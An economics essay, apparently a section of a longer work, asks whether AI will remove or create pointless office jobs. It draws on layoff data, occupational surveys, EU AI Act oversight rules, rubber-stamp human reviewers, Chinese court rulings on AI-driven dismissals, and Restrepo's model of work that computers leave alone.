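By late 2026, AI could do much of the daily work in an office, such as drafting reports, summarising meetings and completing forms. Whether this threatens pointless jobs, and the support they provide, depends on why employers keep them. The two main explanations lead to opposite predictions.

### Two predictions

On the first view, AI should remove pointless jobs before most others. Many of the jobs Graeber collected consist of routine text and paperwork, like Betsy's care-home forms. Software can write an unread report as well as a person can, and small mistakes in it will do no harm. Office employment should then fall fastest in the jobs people find most pointless, while companies produce as much as before.

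On the second view, better machines won't affect these jobs because employers keep them for reasons unrelated to the work, such as a manager's status or a politician's need for votes. A 2023 essay in the magazine Compact asked why companies had not automated more office work long ago, since much of it is repetitive and software far simpler than AI could handle it. It argued that pointless jobs "are, in fact, a response to automation", which is close to Graeber's idea of dummy jobs. Simon's bank never used a program that could replace 25 people, so it might ignore a more capable one too. The number of pointless jobs should then hold steady until an owner, a budget or a boss changes.

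The second argument has a weakness. Before AI, each small, unusual task needed its own program, which was often not worth writing. The writer Cal Newport interviewed several small business owners in 2026 and found that they were using AI to make quick, rough tools for such tasks. So some office work may have survived because automating it cost too much, and that reason is disappearing. However, none of the tools Newport describes made large numbers of jobs unnecessary.

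The sums also show why AI might not single out pointless jobs. The bank technician's tests are worth slightly more than her salary, and the coordinator's reports are worth a third of hers. A third worker, an assistant whom an executive keeps for show, does nothing. Each earns $90,000, and software could do any of their work for $2,000 a year.

| | Value of the work | Employer's gain from dismissing her, before AI | Employer's gain from dismissing her, with AI | Difference AI makes |
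|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technician | $95,000 | −$5,000 | $88,000 | $93,000 |
| Coordinator | $30,000 | $60,000 | $88,000 | $28,000 |
| Idle assistant | $0 | $90,000 | $90,000 | $0 |

AI gives the employer a strong new reason to dismiss the technician but no new reason to dismiss the assistant. The more of a salary is a transfer rather than payment for work, the less AI changes the case for ending it. AI could still threaten the assistant's job indirectly, because a company that lists everybody's tasks to automate them may notice that she has none.

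### What workers would hand over

Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026), in *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, applied Graeber's idea to single tasks instead of whole jobs. They recruited 202 American workers in 22 occupations and asked them about 171 computer-based tasks that they knew well, which produced 620 ratings. For each task, people said how far they agreed with five statements:

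- The task feels pointless.
- Nothing important would change if they stopped doing it.
- It does not contribute to their organisation's goals.
- They would be embarrassed to explain it to an outsider.
- They do it only to satisfy bureaucracy or appearances.

The five answers were correlated closely enough for Ghia and colleagues to combine them into one score. They asked how much each person would want an AI to do the task if it could do the whole task. On a five-point scale, the wish to hand a task over was 0.39 points higher for each standard deviation increase in pointlessness. A task that seemed fairly pointless therefore scored about 0.8 points higher than one that seemed fairly worthwhile. People also thought more pointless tasks would need less of their involvement if an AI helped.

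This supports part of the first prediction, because workers are unlikely to defend tasks they would gladly give away. But the question was about the task, not their pay. Someone whose whole job consists of such tasks might want an AI to do them and still dread losing the salary. The study also measured whether people thought AI could do the work, not whether it could.

The tasks with high scores included processing loan applications and drafting legal documents, which banks and their clients need. One nurse rated ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests as highly purposeful but recording patients' vital signs as less meaningful, although a doctor may rely on those records in an emergency. Ghia and colleagues warn that a task can feel pointless and still serve an important function, and do not recommend eliminating such tasks. Like nursing, nearly every useful job includes some work that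 its holder would rather not do, and AI could take over much of it without ending any jobs.

### AI no longer targets the least meaningful jobs

The first prediction does worse across whole occupations. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) compares how meaningful 417 occupations are with how exposed they are to automation. Its measure of meaning comes from a survey of 2.7 million people by the pay-data company Payscale from 2013 to 2015. For each occupation, it averages the share of workers who were satisfied with their job and the share who thought it made the world a better place.

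They then compared this index with two estimates of exposure. The first, from 2013, gives the probability that computers could take over an occupation. Occupations rated certain to be computerised scored about 17 points lower out of 100 than those rated as having no risk, and exposure explained 27 per cent of the differences between occupations. The second, from 2023, gives the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model, with suitable software, could help people do in half the time. The most exposed occupations scored about 5 points higher than the least exposed, but exposure explained only about 1 per cent of the differences.

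The link between exposure and low meaning has therefore largely disappeared. Both comparisons used the same survey, so the change does not come from jobs becoming more meaningful. It comes from the technology's reach, which now includes teachers, therapists and senior executives. The two estimates also measure different things, and exposure does not necessarily mean job loss, since a teacher may prepare lessons in half the time and keep her job. Still, the most exposed occupations are not the ones whose workers see the least value in them, which is evidence against the idea that AI is about to remove pointless jobs first.

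### American jobs and layoffs

The overall American job figures show little sign of AI. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. The loss is well below the roughly 122,000 jobs that government statisticians require to call a monthly change statistically significant. Unemployment fell to 4.0 per cent, partly because the labour force shrank by about 178,000 people. One economist quoted in the article described the country as stuck in a "low hire, low fire" situation.

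Office workers had lower unemployment than the workforce as a whole in October. The rate was 2.1 per cent in management, business and finance occupations and 3.7 per cent in office support, compared with 3.9 per cent overall before seasonal adjustment, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Professional and business services, which include many of the consultants and corporate lawyers Graeber suspected of having bullshit jobs, had added 269,000 jobs in a year, though later revisions may lower that number. Unemployment in the information industry was higher, at 6.4 per cent.

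Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, and the total is about 0.13 per cent of American payroll jobs. If 5 per cent of American workers had useless jobs, the bottom of the range that surveys suggest, there would be about 8 million such jobs. Even if all 208,000 lost jobs had been useless, AI would have removed less than 3 per cent of the 8 million.

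The count misses jobs that disappear when a company freezes hiring or does not replace people who leave. Goldman also used a model to estimate the whole effect, and in June put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries AI affects. That matters when the economy is adding few jobs, and the average monthly gain in the year before October was 48,000.

Goldman sees the losses mainly in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. Marketing fits the first prediction well, because marketing professionals were among those most likely to say in Dur and van Lent's survey that their work was useless to society. Customer service fits it badly, since customers call because they need something. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a Goldman memo in late October described effects spreading to finance, telecommunications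 and administrative services.

### Young workers

The clearest pattern is among people starting their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to compare occupations more and less exposed to AI. By September 2025, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the more exposed occupations had fallen by 16 per cent relative to the others. The paper's August 2026 revision, with data to June, put the gap at 19 per cent. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of economy-wide job losses.

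The gap comes mostly from companies hiring fewer young people, not from dismissing more of them. It is concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them. In occupations where AI mostly helps workers with their tasks, employment is flat or rising.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all this. The pattern is weaker when they account for education, some of it began before generative AI, and it is stronger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Two other studies from September 2026 seem to disagree:

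- *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI started out with employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13 per cent lower. Part of the fall in earnings came from graduates moving into lower-paying industries.
- Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026, compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but still showed no significant rise.

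Both results could be right. Fairlie and Wu looked at recent graduates as a group, whereas the Census Bureau paper focused on the most exposed subjects, whose losses may be too small to show in the total. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst but took a lower-paid job in a shop also doesn't count as unemployed.

None of this suggests that companies are clearing out pointless jobs. Junior analysts and programmers tend to do standardised work that their seniors use, so AI is probably replacing useful tasks. And if managers prefer a quiet life, leaving a post empty is much easier than dismissing somebody they know. Older workers would then keep their jobs, needed or not, while young people who can't get hired would receive none of the support that these salaries provide.

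### Companies that use AI in Europe

In Europe, companies that use AI do not seem to be cutting staff. In March 2026 the ECB, the euro area's central bank, published a comparison of companies that use AI with companies that don't. After accounting for size, age, industry, profits, investment and other factors, it found no significant difference in how many jobs they created or cut. Companies that used AI heavily were about 4 per cent more likely to hire. *AI not hitting European jobs for now, says ECB* (Free Malaysia Today, 2026) reports that the comparison covered 3,500 companies and that the economists warned that the later effects were uncertain.

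A company may both invest in AI and hire people because it expects to grow, so the 4 per cent does not show that AI creates jobs. The figure also describes only heavy users of AI, who are a small group. Another ECB study found that about 70 per cent of euro-area firms used AI in 2025 but only 7 per cent called their use significant, according to Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026). If the proportion was similar among the 3,500 companies, only about 250 were heavy users.

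Jobs may survive AI partly because the time it saves is spread across many workers. Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026) reports that 52 per cent of euro-area workers in an ECB survey used AI at work, and that the typical user saved three hours a week. At those rates, a company of 100 people would save about 156 hours a week, about as many as four full-time employees work, but it would still need each of the 52 people using AI. It could remove four posts only by reorganising everybody's work, which managers may not think worth the trouble.

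### Cutting layers of managers

Some large employers have done this with their managers, though not mainly because of AI. In September 2024 Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, told each large division to raise its ratio of non-managers to managers by at least 15 per cent within about six months. In a division with 700 non-managers and 100 managers, about 13 managers would have to leave or stop managing. Jassy complained that rapid hiring had produced "pre-meetings for the pre-meetings for the decision meetings".

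Amazon announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts in October 2025 and another 16,000 the following January. Its October message to staff mentioned AI as a reason to become leaner. But a few days later its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the October cuts were not really driven by money or, at that point, by AI. He attributed them to culture and said the company had ended up with too many people and layers.

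Google told its staff in August 2025 that it had 35 per cent fewer managers of very small teams than a year earlier. Many of the former managers stayed at the company in jobs without subordinates, so Google seems to have decided that it had too many managers rather than too many employees.

Both cases fit the second prediction better than the first. No machine took over these managers' work. Executives tolerated the extra layers while business was booming, then changed their minds and removed them, much as Twitter's new owner cut its staff. The cuts don't show that all of those managers were unnecessary, since an executive can misjudge a manager's value as easily as an engineer can.

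### Layoffs blamed on AI

Amazon gave two different explanations within days, so a company's stated reason may tell us little. Chief executives sound more modern and less careless when they blame AI for layoffs than when they admit to hiring too many people or to falling sales. Fairlie and Wu quote the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who argues that AI has been a convenient scapegoat because until December 2025 it was not good enough to do any of the jobs that companies were cutting. Andreessen invests in AI companies, so he has an interest in clearing AI of blame. But if he is right, many of these layoffs are better evidence of overstaffing than of automation.

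The monthly numbers also seem to reflect changes in how companies label job cuts more than changes in technology. Lichtenberg cites the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which counted 38,579 announced job cuts blamed on AI in May 2026 and 1,265 in October. AI did not become less capable in those months. A few big announcements can swing a single month, but companies had also begun to cite economic conditions, rather than AI, as their main reason.

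AI can lead companies to cut jobs even if it does none of the work. Companies around the world are on course to spend more than a trillion dollars on AI equipment and buildings in 2026, and they have to fund that spending somehow. Andy Challenger, of the same firm, has said that the money for these roles is going to AI whether or not AI replaces the people in them. If a company dismisses 100 people on $90,000 each to pay for $9 million of computing power, it can truthfully say that it made the cuts because of AI, even though AI has not taken over those people's work.

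Counts based on company announcements can also be too low. They miss the jobs lost when a company stops hiring junior staff because AI drafts its documents, since the company doesn't announce this.

### Removing a job does not show that it was pointless

Diesel engines made most railway firemen unnecessary, but shovelling coal on a steam locomotive had not been pointless. Office work that software takes over was not pointless either, because a company that pays for software to do the work still wants it done and has only found a cheaper way to do it.

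As with a post left vacant, the better evidence of whether a job was make-work is how the company does once the work has stopped. Even that can be hard to interpret. If colleagues absorb the work, the office may have been overstaffed, or the colleagues may now be working unpaid evenings. The count of 208,000 layoffs includes none of this, so it does not show how many of the jobs were make-work.

A job's survival doesn't show that it is useful either, especially in good times. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the Goldman economist Joseph Briggs's finding that companies tend to automate work and cut staff when the economy slows. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks, secretaries and machine operators, held steady while the economy grew, but dropped sharply in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and never recovered.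 Briggs also studied 25 occupations that earlier technologies had disrupted. They lost an extra 4 per cent of their jobs over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose.

This pattern suggests that companies keep some people they could already do without until a recession forces a decision. If so, their salaries are partly transfers, though only until the next recession. It also means low unemployment in 2026 is weak evidence for the second prediction. Briggs expects AI to displace up to 9 per cent of workers during the transition, assuming it eventually raises productivity by 15 per cent. He thinks a downturn would speed up the displacement.

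People who lose their jobs to AI already have a hard time finding other work. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that they take about five weeks longer to find a new job, and that workers aged 35 and over are the worst affected. Somebody on $90,000 a year would lose about $8,700 in pay over those five weeks, before counting any drop in salary in the next job. In a recession, companies would also dismiss people whose work was useful, so it would be even harder to tell which of the lost jobs had been pointless.

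## How AI could add unneeded jobs

Software that takes over office work can also create more of it. Employers may need people to check its output or read the extra documents it makes possible, and courts may protect some existing jobs. In Graeber's account of automation, societies will also invent new office jobs to replace the ones machines take. Any of these could produce jobs that cost more than they are worth, but most could also produce useful ones.

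### Checking because the law requires it

The EU's AI Act requires human supervision of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit decisions. *Article 14* of the Act requires supervisors to be able to understand the system's limits, overrule it and stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm each match before anybody acts on it, although the law can exempt police and border control.

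These duties have not had time to create many jobs. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for hiring and credit systems. The duties may create few jobs even once they apply. When the European Commission proposed the law in 2021, it estimated that supervision would cost a business using a high-risk system about €5,000 to €8,000 a year, enough to pay a reviewer on €60,000 a year for four to seven weeks. The estimate predates ChatGPT, so the real cost could be much higher.

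Whether a legally required reviewer is worth her salary depends mostly on how much she has to review. Suppose she earns $90,000 and checks 20,000 AI decisions a year, or about five minutes for each. Two per cent of the decisions are wrong, and each wrong one costs somebody $1,000. If she catches half of the 400 errors, she prevents $200,000 of harm. Now suppose her title, her signature and the law stay the same, but her employer gives her 200,000 decisions a year, leaving 30 seconds for each. If she catches only 1 per cent of the 4,000 errors, she prevents $40,000 of harm, which is less than half her salary.

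Better software can make her unnecessary too. If only 40 of the original 20,000 decisions were wrong, catching them all would prevent at most $40,000 of harm. The law would still require her, much as the national agreement required firemen on diesel trains. The best defence of her job is that rare errors can be expensive. If each of the 40 cost $10,000, she would be worth keeping even if she caught only a quarter of them.

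### When a reviewer only signs

Reviewers can do real work alongside AI. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested software that helps people check debt cases in which the person sued has not responded, and that cites the passages it relies on. Reviewers had to confirm, for example, that the creditor had the right address and that the debt was not too old to collect. With the software, their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, or 6 per cent, and they needed over 25 per cent less time. They also made 62 per cent fewer errors about the balance owed. To know whether the reviewers are worth paying for, we would also need to know how accurate the software is without them.

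People do much worse when they start from a machine's wrong answer. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing by the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong. In the published study, even the most experienced readers were right 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46 per cent when it was wrong. So even a highly qualified reviewer can miss the errors she was hired to catch.

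Some reviewers barely look at the cases they sign off. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had used a computer system to reject more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report's description of the system. If the figure is right, the doctors could not have read the patients' files, and their signatures added nothing to the decisions.

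Other reviewers can't change what they review. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that gave about 40 per cent of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. EDPS notes that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to alter how the regulator applied the algorithm. It adds that people with the formal right to overrule a system may be afraid to, because they will look foolish if the system turns out to be right.

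*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists several ways to keep reviewers alert, such as having them make their own judgment before they see the machine's, asking them to give reasons when they agree as well as when they disagree, and checking a sample of their approvals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that automation bias varies with the task, the design of the software and how accountable people are for the result. But most ways of keeping reviewers alert take time, and companies usually buy the software to save time. The more decisions an employer gives each reviewer, the more likely she is to approve them without checking.

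A regulator may not be able to tell whether a reviewer is supervising an AI system or only signing. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is hard to define when supervision is effective, let alone test for it. Companies can more easily prove that they have procedures. According to the law firm DLA Piper, an EDPS checklist covers training, logs, performance indicators, appeals and analysis after failures. These records may help catch bad supervision, but somebody has to compile them. If the reviewer only signs, the person who documents her work is in the same position as Betsy, who filled in forms about care-home residents' leisure.

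A company can benefit from paying someone to sign off on an AI's decisions even if this improves none of them, because it gives the company somebody to blame. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) warns against using human overseers this way. If a reviewer earning $90,000 a year saves her employer $150,000 a year in fines and lawsuits without preventing any errors, her job has almost no value to society. Her salary still isn't welfare, because the company saves more than it pays her.

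### The case that checking becomes valuable

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that the best-paid workers will be those who can judge an AI's output and take responsibility for it. The cost of having AI do a task keeps falling as computing gets cheaper, but verifying the result takes human time and experience, which don't get cheaper in the same way. As a result, AI can do more and more work that nobody can afford to check. Catalini, Hui and Wu therefore expect growth to depend on how much people can verify.

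They sort work into four groups:

| | People can afford to verify it | People can't afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Machines do it and people check it | Machines do it unchecked, and hidden errors build up |
| **Expensive to automate** | People do it | People do it and rely on experience |

In the first group, checking is ordinary useful work. Pointless checking is more likely for tasks that are cheap to automate but expensive to verify. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to use unverified AI for these tasks because each company keeps the savings but shares the risk with everybody else. If a law requires a human check that nobody can afford to do properly, the company will probably hire somebody to sign off without properly checking.

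Good checkers could also become rarer. People learn to judge work by doing simpler versions of it, but in occupations exposed to AI, companies have stopped hiring the young workers who would normally do this. Senior staff write down what they know in a form that can train their replacements. On this argument, a junior post that produces little today might be worth keeping as training, just as a hoarded worker is worth keeping for the next boom. But a company that trains a junior may lose her to a rival, so it has less reason to pay for the training than society does.

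AI may also take over the checking, however. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which tests an AI reviewer on companies' quarterly accounts, reports that companies already use AI to review AI drafts on a large scale. Catalini and colleagues warn that this creates false confidence, because two similar systems can miss the same errors. That is a good reason for caution, but a tired person with 30 seconds per document would not necessarily catch more. Their argument also rests on a model rather than measurements, and high pay for a few expert verifiers would not create jobs for millions of ordinary office workers.

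### More to read

AI also makes text very easy to produce, so people may write more reports, applications and complaints, which other people then have to read. The Irish Times' *Will artificial intelligence kill off the desk job?* (2026) suggests that more output might need more co-ordination and decision-making. Some of that work would be useful. A company that can easily draft ten product plans instead of one may choose a better plan, but someone has to compare them.

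Job applications show how the extra text can be useless overall. Suppose 100 people each apply for five of 100 jobs, so employers receive 500 applications. If each person uses AI to apply for 50 jobs, employers receive 5,000 applications, but the same 100 people still fill the same 100 jobs. Nobody can safely go back to five applications while the others send 50. This resembles the two drinks companies whose marketing teams cancel out. In June 2025 The New York Times reported that applications on LinkedIn had risen by more than 45 per cent in a year, to about 11,000 a minute. AI was probably only part of the reason, since people also apply for more jobs when few companies are hiring.

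In September 2025 the Harvard Business Review published a survey about "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but that somebody else has to correct or redo. BetterUp Labs, the research arm of a company that sells coaching to employers, ran the survey with Stanford University's Social Media Lab. Of 1,150 full-time American office workers, 40 per cent said they had received workslop in the previous month. They estimated that each case took them almost two hours to deal with. The researchers used the respondents' salaries to estimate the cost at $186 a month for each person affected.

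For a company of 10,000 people, this comes to more than $9 million a year, or roughly the salaries of 100 people on $90,000. If the company hired 100 people to handle the extra work, they would be cleaning up after their colleagues, much like Graeber's duct tapers. Each would be worth the salary only as long as the workslop kept coming.

The survey is weak evidence that this is happening. Respondents had to guess which documents came from AI and remember how long they spent dealing with them. The researchers did not measure how much time colleagues' bad work had wasted before AI, or how much time AI saved the people who sent the documents. BetterUp also benefits if employers believe their staff need help working with AI. Still, the survey makes it plausible that some of the time AI saves one person is lost by another, without either of them noticing.

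Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard have better data on how these effects balance. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, office clerks, journalists and teachers, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Users said that chatbots saved them about 3 per cent of their working time, a little over an hour a week. Chatbots had created new tasks for 8.4 per cent of workers, including some who did not use them. Teachers, for example, had to check whether pupils had written their own homework.

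Schools need the homework check only because of chatbots, but it became part of existing jobs. Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots had close to zero effect on recorded hours and pay, and they could rule out average effects larger than about 1 per cent. They surveyed people in 2023 and 2024, before AI could complete long tasks alone, so the effects may be different now.

The strongest counter-argument to this route is that AI can also read. If software drafts the 5,000 applications and other software sorts them, most of the extra paperwork wastes computing power but needs no people. The extra reading creates jobs only where people don't trust software to do it or the law doesn't allow it.

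### Courts and contracts

Employers can also keep people they no longer need because dismissing them is illegal or expensive. Two clear cases involving AI arose in China in 2025 and 2026.

A man the court identified only as Zhou checked the accuracy of answers from AI models at a technology company in Hangzhou. Michigan Public's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026) reports that he earned 300,000 yuan a year, or about $43,900, until AI took over the work. The company offered him a lower position with a 40 per cent pay cut and dismissed him when he refused. An arbitrator, a district court and then the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court all found the dismissal unlawful. Swezey (2026), in *Chinese court rules firms can't lay off workers on AI grounds*, quotes the court's finding that the company was not in the kind of difficulty that allows dismissal. The case also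 suggests that checking AI may not be a safe career.

The other case involved a Beijing worker who had entered map data by hand since 2009. Companies in China may end a contract when an "objective major change" makes it impossible to continue. According to Caixin's *Chinese Courts Rule Companies Cannot Fire Workers Simply to Replace Them* (2026), the arbitrators had to decide whether AI counted as such a change. They decided that it did not, because the company had chosen to adopt AI, and said the company was making its employee bear the cost of the new technology.

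These rulings help workers but don't necessarily keep anyone in a job. Jungco (2026), in *Chinese Court Sets Limits on AI-Driven Firings*, reports that Zhou received just over 260,000 yuan in compensation, a little more than ten months' pay. If AI can do his work for almost nothing, his employer recovers that sum within a year. The ruling therefore works like an open, temporary transfer from the employer to the worker. A company that follows the rules and retrains its staff might keep them longer, in useful or useless jobs.

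In one Australian case, the protected jobs were needed. In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank said it would cut 45 customer service jobs because an AI system was answering calls. The Finance Sector Union challenged the decision at the country's workplace tribunal and said calls were increasing. In August the bank apologised, reversed the cuts and admitted the jobs had not been redundant. An outsider who knew only that a union had stopped a bank from replacing people with AI might have mistaken this for featherbedding.

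Union contracts can also slow the adoption of AI without setting the number of staff. In late 2025 an arbitrator found that the news organisation Politico had broken its agreement with its journalists by launching AI products without the required notice and human oversight. The agreement gave the journalists a say in how the company used AI but did not ban it.

There is little evidence for this route. Dur and van Lent did not find more useless jobs in countries with strict dismissal laws, but their data predate modern AI. These laws protect people who already have jobs, so a company can still shrink by not replacing those who leave. If dismissal becomes more expensive, companies may hire even fewer young people.

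### Offices for show

The most sweeping forecast is in Lawrence's *What happens if mass unemployment never arrives*. Lawrence, who invests in computing hardware, expects AI to become better than people at nearly everything and politicians to prevent mass unemployment anyway. Lawrence predicts that by the late 2020s office jobs in rich countries will mainly consist of supervising AI, mostly for show. Staff would hold meetings about what the AI is doing and approve its decisions, rarely overruling them. An eight-hour day might contain two hours of real work.

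Lawrence uses Graeber's five types to describe these jobs. Box tickers will approve decisions because a regulator or an insurer wants a human name on them, and duct tapers will deal with cases that fall between two AI systems. Flunkies will reassure customers that somebody has read their application. Lawrence describes the result as a kind of universal basic income with full employment. This comes close to the hidden-welfare claim, although Lawrence thinks employers and governments will preserve the jobs partly because people need something to do as well as money.

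Parts of this already exist. Reviewers sign what they have not read, and managers hold meetings about meetings. But Lawrence's evidence for the trend is that unemployment has stayed low while productivity figures remain puzzling. That would also be true if AI had not yet changed most jobs much, or if people were doing useful work that the figures don't measure.

The bigger gap is in explaining why a government's fear of unemployment would lead private companies to keep workers they don't need. Companies decide whom they employ, and they would rather cut costs. Amazon and Google both removed layers of managers while unemployment was low, and nobody stopped them. Politicians can subsidise jobs or forbid dismissals, but they would have to do so on a very large scale to produce the future that Lawrence describes.

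### Work that computers leave alone

The economist Pascual Restrepo expects many jobs to survive for a different reason. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), he imagines a world in which AI can do every kind of work, including physical work, if it has enough computing power. Computing power keeps growing but is always limited, so people have to choose what to use it for.

He divides work into two kinds:

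- **Bottleneck work** must expand, or become enormously expensive, if the economy is to keep growing. His examples include producing energy, growing food and advancing science.
- **Supplementary work** can stay at the same level while everything else grows. His examples include hospitality, the arts, design, customer support and the work of judges.

All bottleneck work is eventually automated, at least partly. If only people could produce energy, for instance, its supply would stop growing and its price would rise until it was worth using computers to produce more. Supplementary work need not be automated, so people may go on doing some of it indefinitely.

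Suppose it takes 15 units of computing power to replicate an hour of a hotel receptionist's work, and each unit can produce $2 of value elsewhere. Automating the hour would cost $30. If guests valued the hour at $20, the hotel would leave the job to a person and pay about $20. If they valued it at $40, the job would be worth automating, and the wage could not stay above $30. In general, if *α* is the computing power needed to replicate an hour of work and *A* is the value a unit of it can produce elsewhere, the hourly wage can't stay above *A* × *α*.

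Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, explains this by saying that most of what people do isn't important enough to replace. Such work can still be useful. The receptionist produces $20 of value for $20 of pay, so she receives no transfer, and the guests would be worse off without her. "Supplementary" means only that the economy could keep growing without any increase in this work. Restrepo's list includes art and justice, which few people would call pointless.

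Restrepo's model can't produce pointless jobs, because it assumes competitive markets in which everybody earns what the last worker of their kind adds to output. It leaves out managers who want subordinates and politicians who want votes. The coordinator's job also has little protection in the model, because software needs so little computing power to write her reports that they are worth automating even though they aren't essential to growth. The jobs that survive are those that would take a lot of computing power to replace, and these are probably more common in hotels than in head offices.

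The model explains where the money for pointless jobs might come from. In the simplest case, where computers can do all work, total output in the long run is *A* × (*Q* + *H*), where *Q* is the supply of computing power and *H* is the amount needed to replicate everything people do. Workers' share of income is *H* / (*Q* + *H*). If *H* and *Q* are both 100, workers receive half of all income. If *Q* rises to 9,900, they receive 1 per cent, although their total wages have not fallen. The other 99 per cent goes to the computers' owners.

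Under his assumptions, Restrepo finds that workers as a group would earn more than before AI, though some could lose a great deal. But he thinks they would lose the sense that others depend on them. Today the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped, whereas in his model "we would not be missed". People could feel useless even in jobs that are worth what they pay. A survey like YouGov's would probably find far more people who say their jobs make no meaningful contribution, even if employers had created no make-work.

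### Wanting a person

A rival forecast is that people will want some work done by humans even when machines do it better. Chess players still have audiences, although computers have been stronger for decades. Patients may want a doctor to give them bad news, and many people would refuse to let a machine sentence them to prison. Catalini and colleagues also expect people to find work whose value comes from status and human connection. As people get richer, they could spend more on this kind of work, and it might employ many of those who leave office jobs.

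A bank might employ a loan officer who explains the software's decisions and never changes one. If customers choose that bank, and pay slightly more, because they prefer to talk to a person, the officer earns her salary, even though Lawrence would count hers as a flunky's job. But if she tells customers she has reviewed their applications when she hasn't, the job is fraudulent, because they are paying for a review they don't get.

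Restrepo doubts that the human touch will count for much. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from a far better AI doctor because it lacked empathy. This is convincing for medicine, where the result matters most, but less so for a concert, a wedding or a trial, where the presence of people is part of what we want. But the human touch matters little in much white-collar work, since hardly anybody cares whether a human reconciled the accounts.

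### Who would pay

AI could produce large numbers of disguised welfare jobs only if somebody has income to share, a reason to share it through salaries, and protection from competitors who don't share theirs.

If AI makes the economy much richer and most of the gain goes to the owners of computers, those owners or the governments that tax them could afford many unneeded salaries. If AI displaced 9 per cent of American workers, the top of Goldman's forecast, paying all of them (about 14 million people) $55,000 a year would cost roughly $770 billion, not counting managers and offices. Most of them would probably find other work, so this is closer to an upper limit.

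Protection from rivals is harder to find. Suppose a company employs 100 people at $90,000 a year each, and AI can do all their work for $200,000 a year. Dismissing them saves $8.8 million a year. If rivals do the same and cut their prices, the company has to match them, and keeping the staff would then reduce its profit by $8.8 million a year. AI would have made the economy richer without leaving this company any extra money to share. A company with little competition could keep the staff, but a manager who wanted to avoid the trouble of layoffs could no longer tell the owners that the work required all those people.

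A rule that applies to every company solves part of the problem, as the national agreement on railway firemen did. The AI Act also applies to every company, but its supervision duties are meant to prevent harm, and they would create a few weeks of work per system if the Commission's estimate is roughly right. A stricter rule, such as a minimum number of human staff, would protect more jobs. It would also raise prices, and companies in countries without the rule could take the customers, as trucks took freight from the railways.

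Governments face no such rivals, which makes them the most likely source of large-scale disguised support. They could tax AI's profits and use the money to hire people into ministries, councils and public agencies. Kuwait already shares its oil income this way. AI profits could take the place of oil income, although the owners of computers, unlike oil wells, can move abroad. Restrepo suggests more open methods, such as a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing the returns.

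A government with that much money would have less reason to disguise the transfer if voters accepted open payments. Such payments might be popular if most voters had lost office jobs or expected to. If only a minority had, the majority might object to supporting them, and a post in a planning department would be easier to defend than a cheque. Pointless public jobs therefore seem most likely where AI displaces enough people to worry politicians but too few to outvote opponents of open payments.
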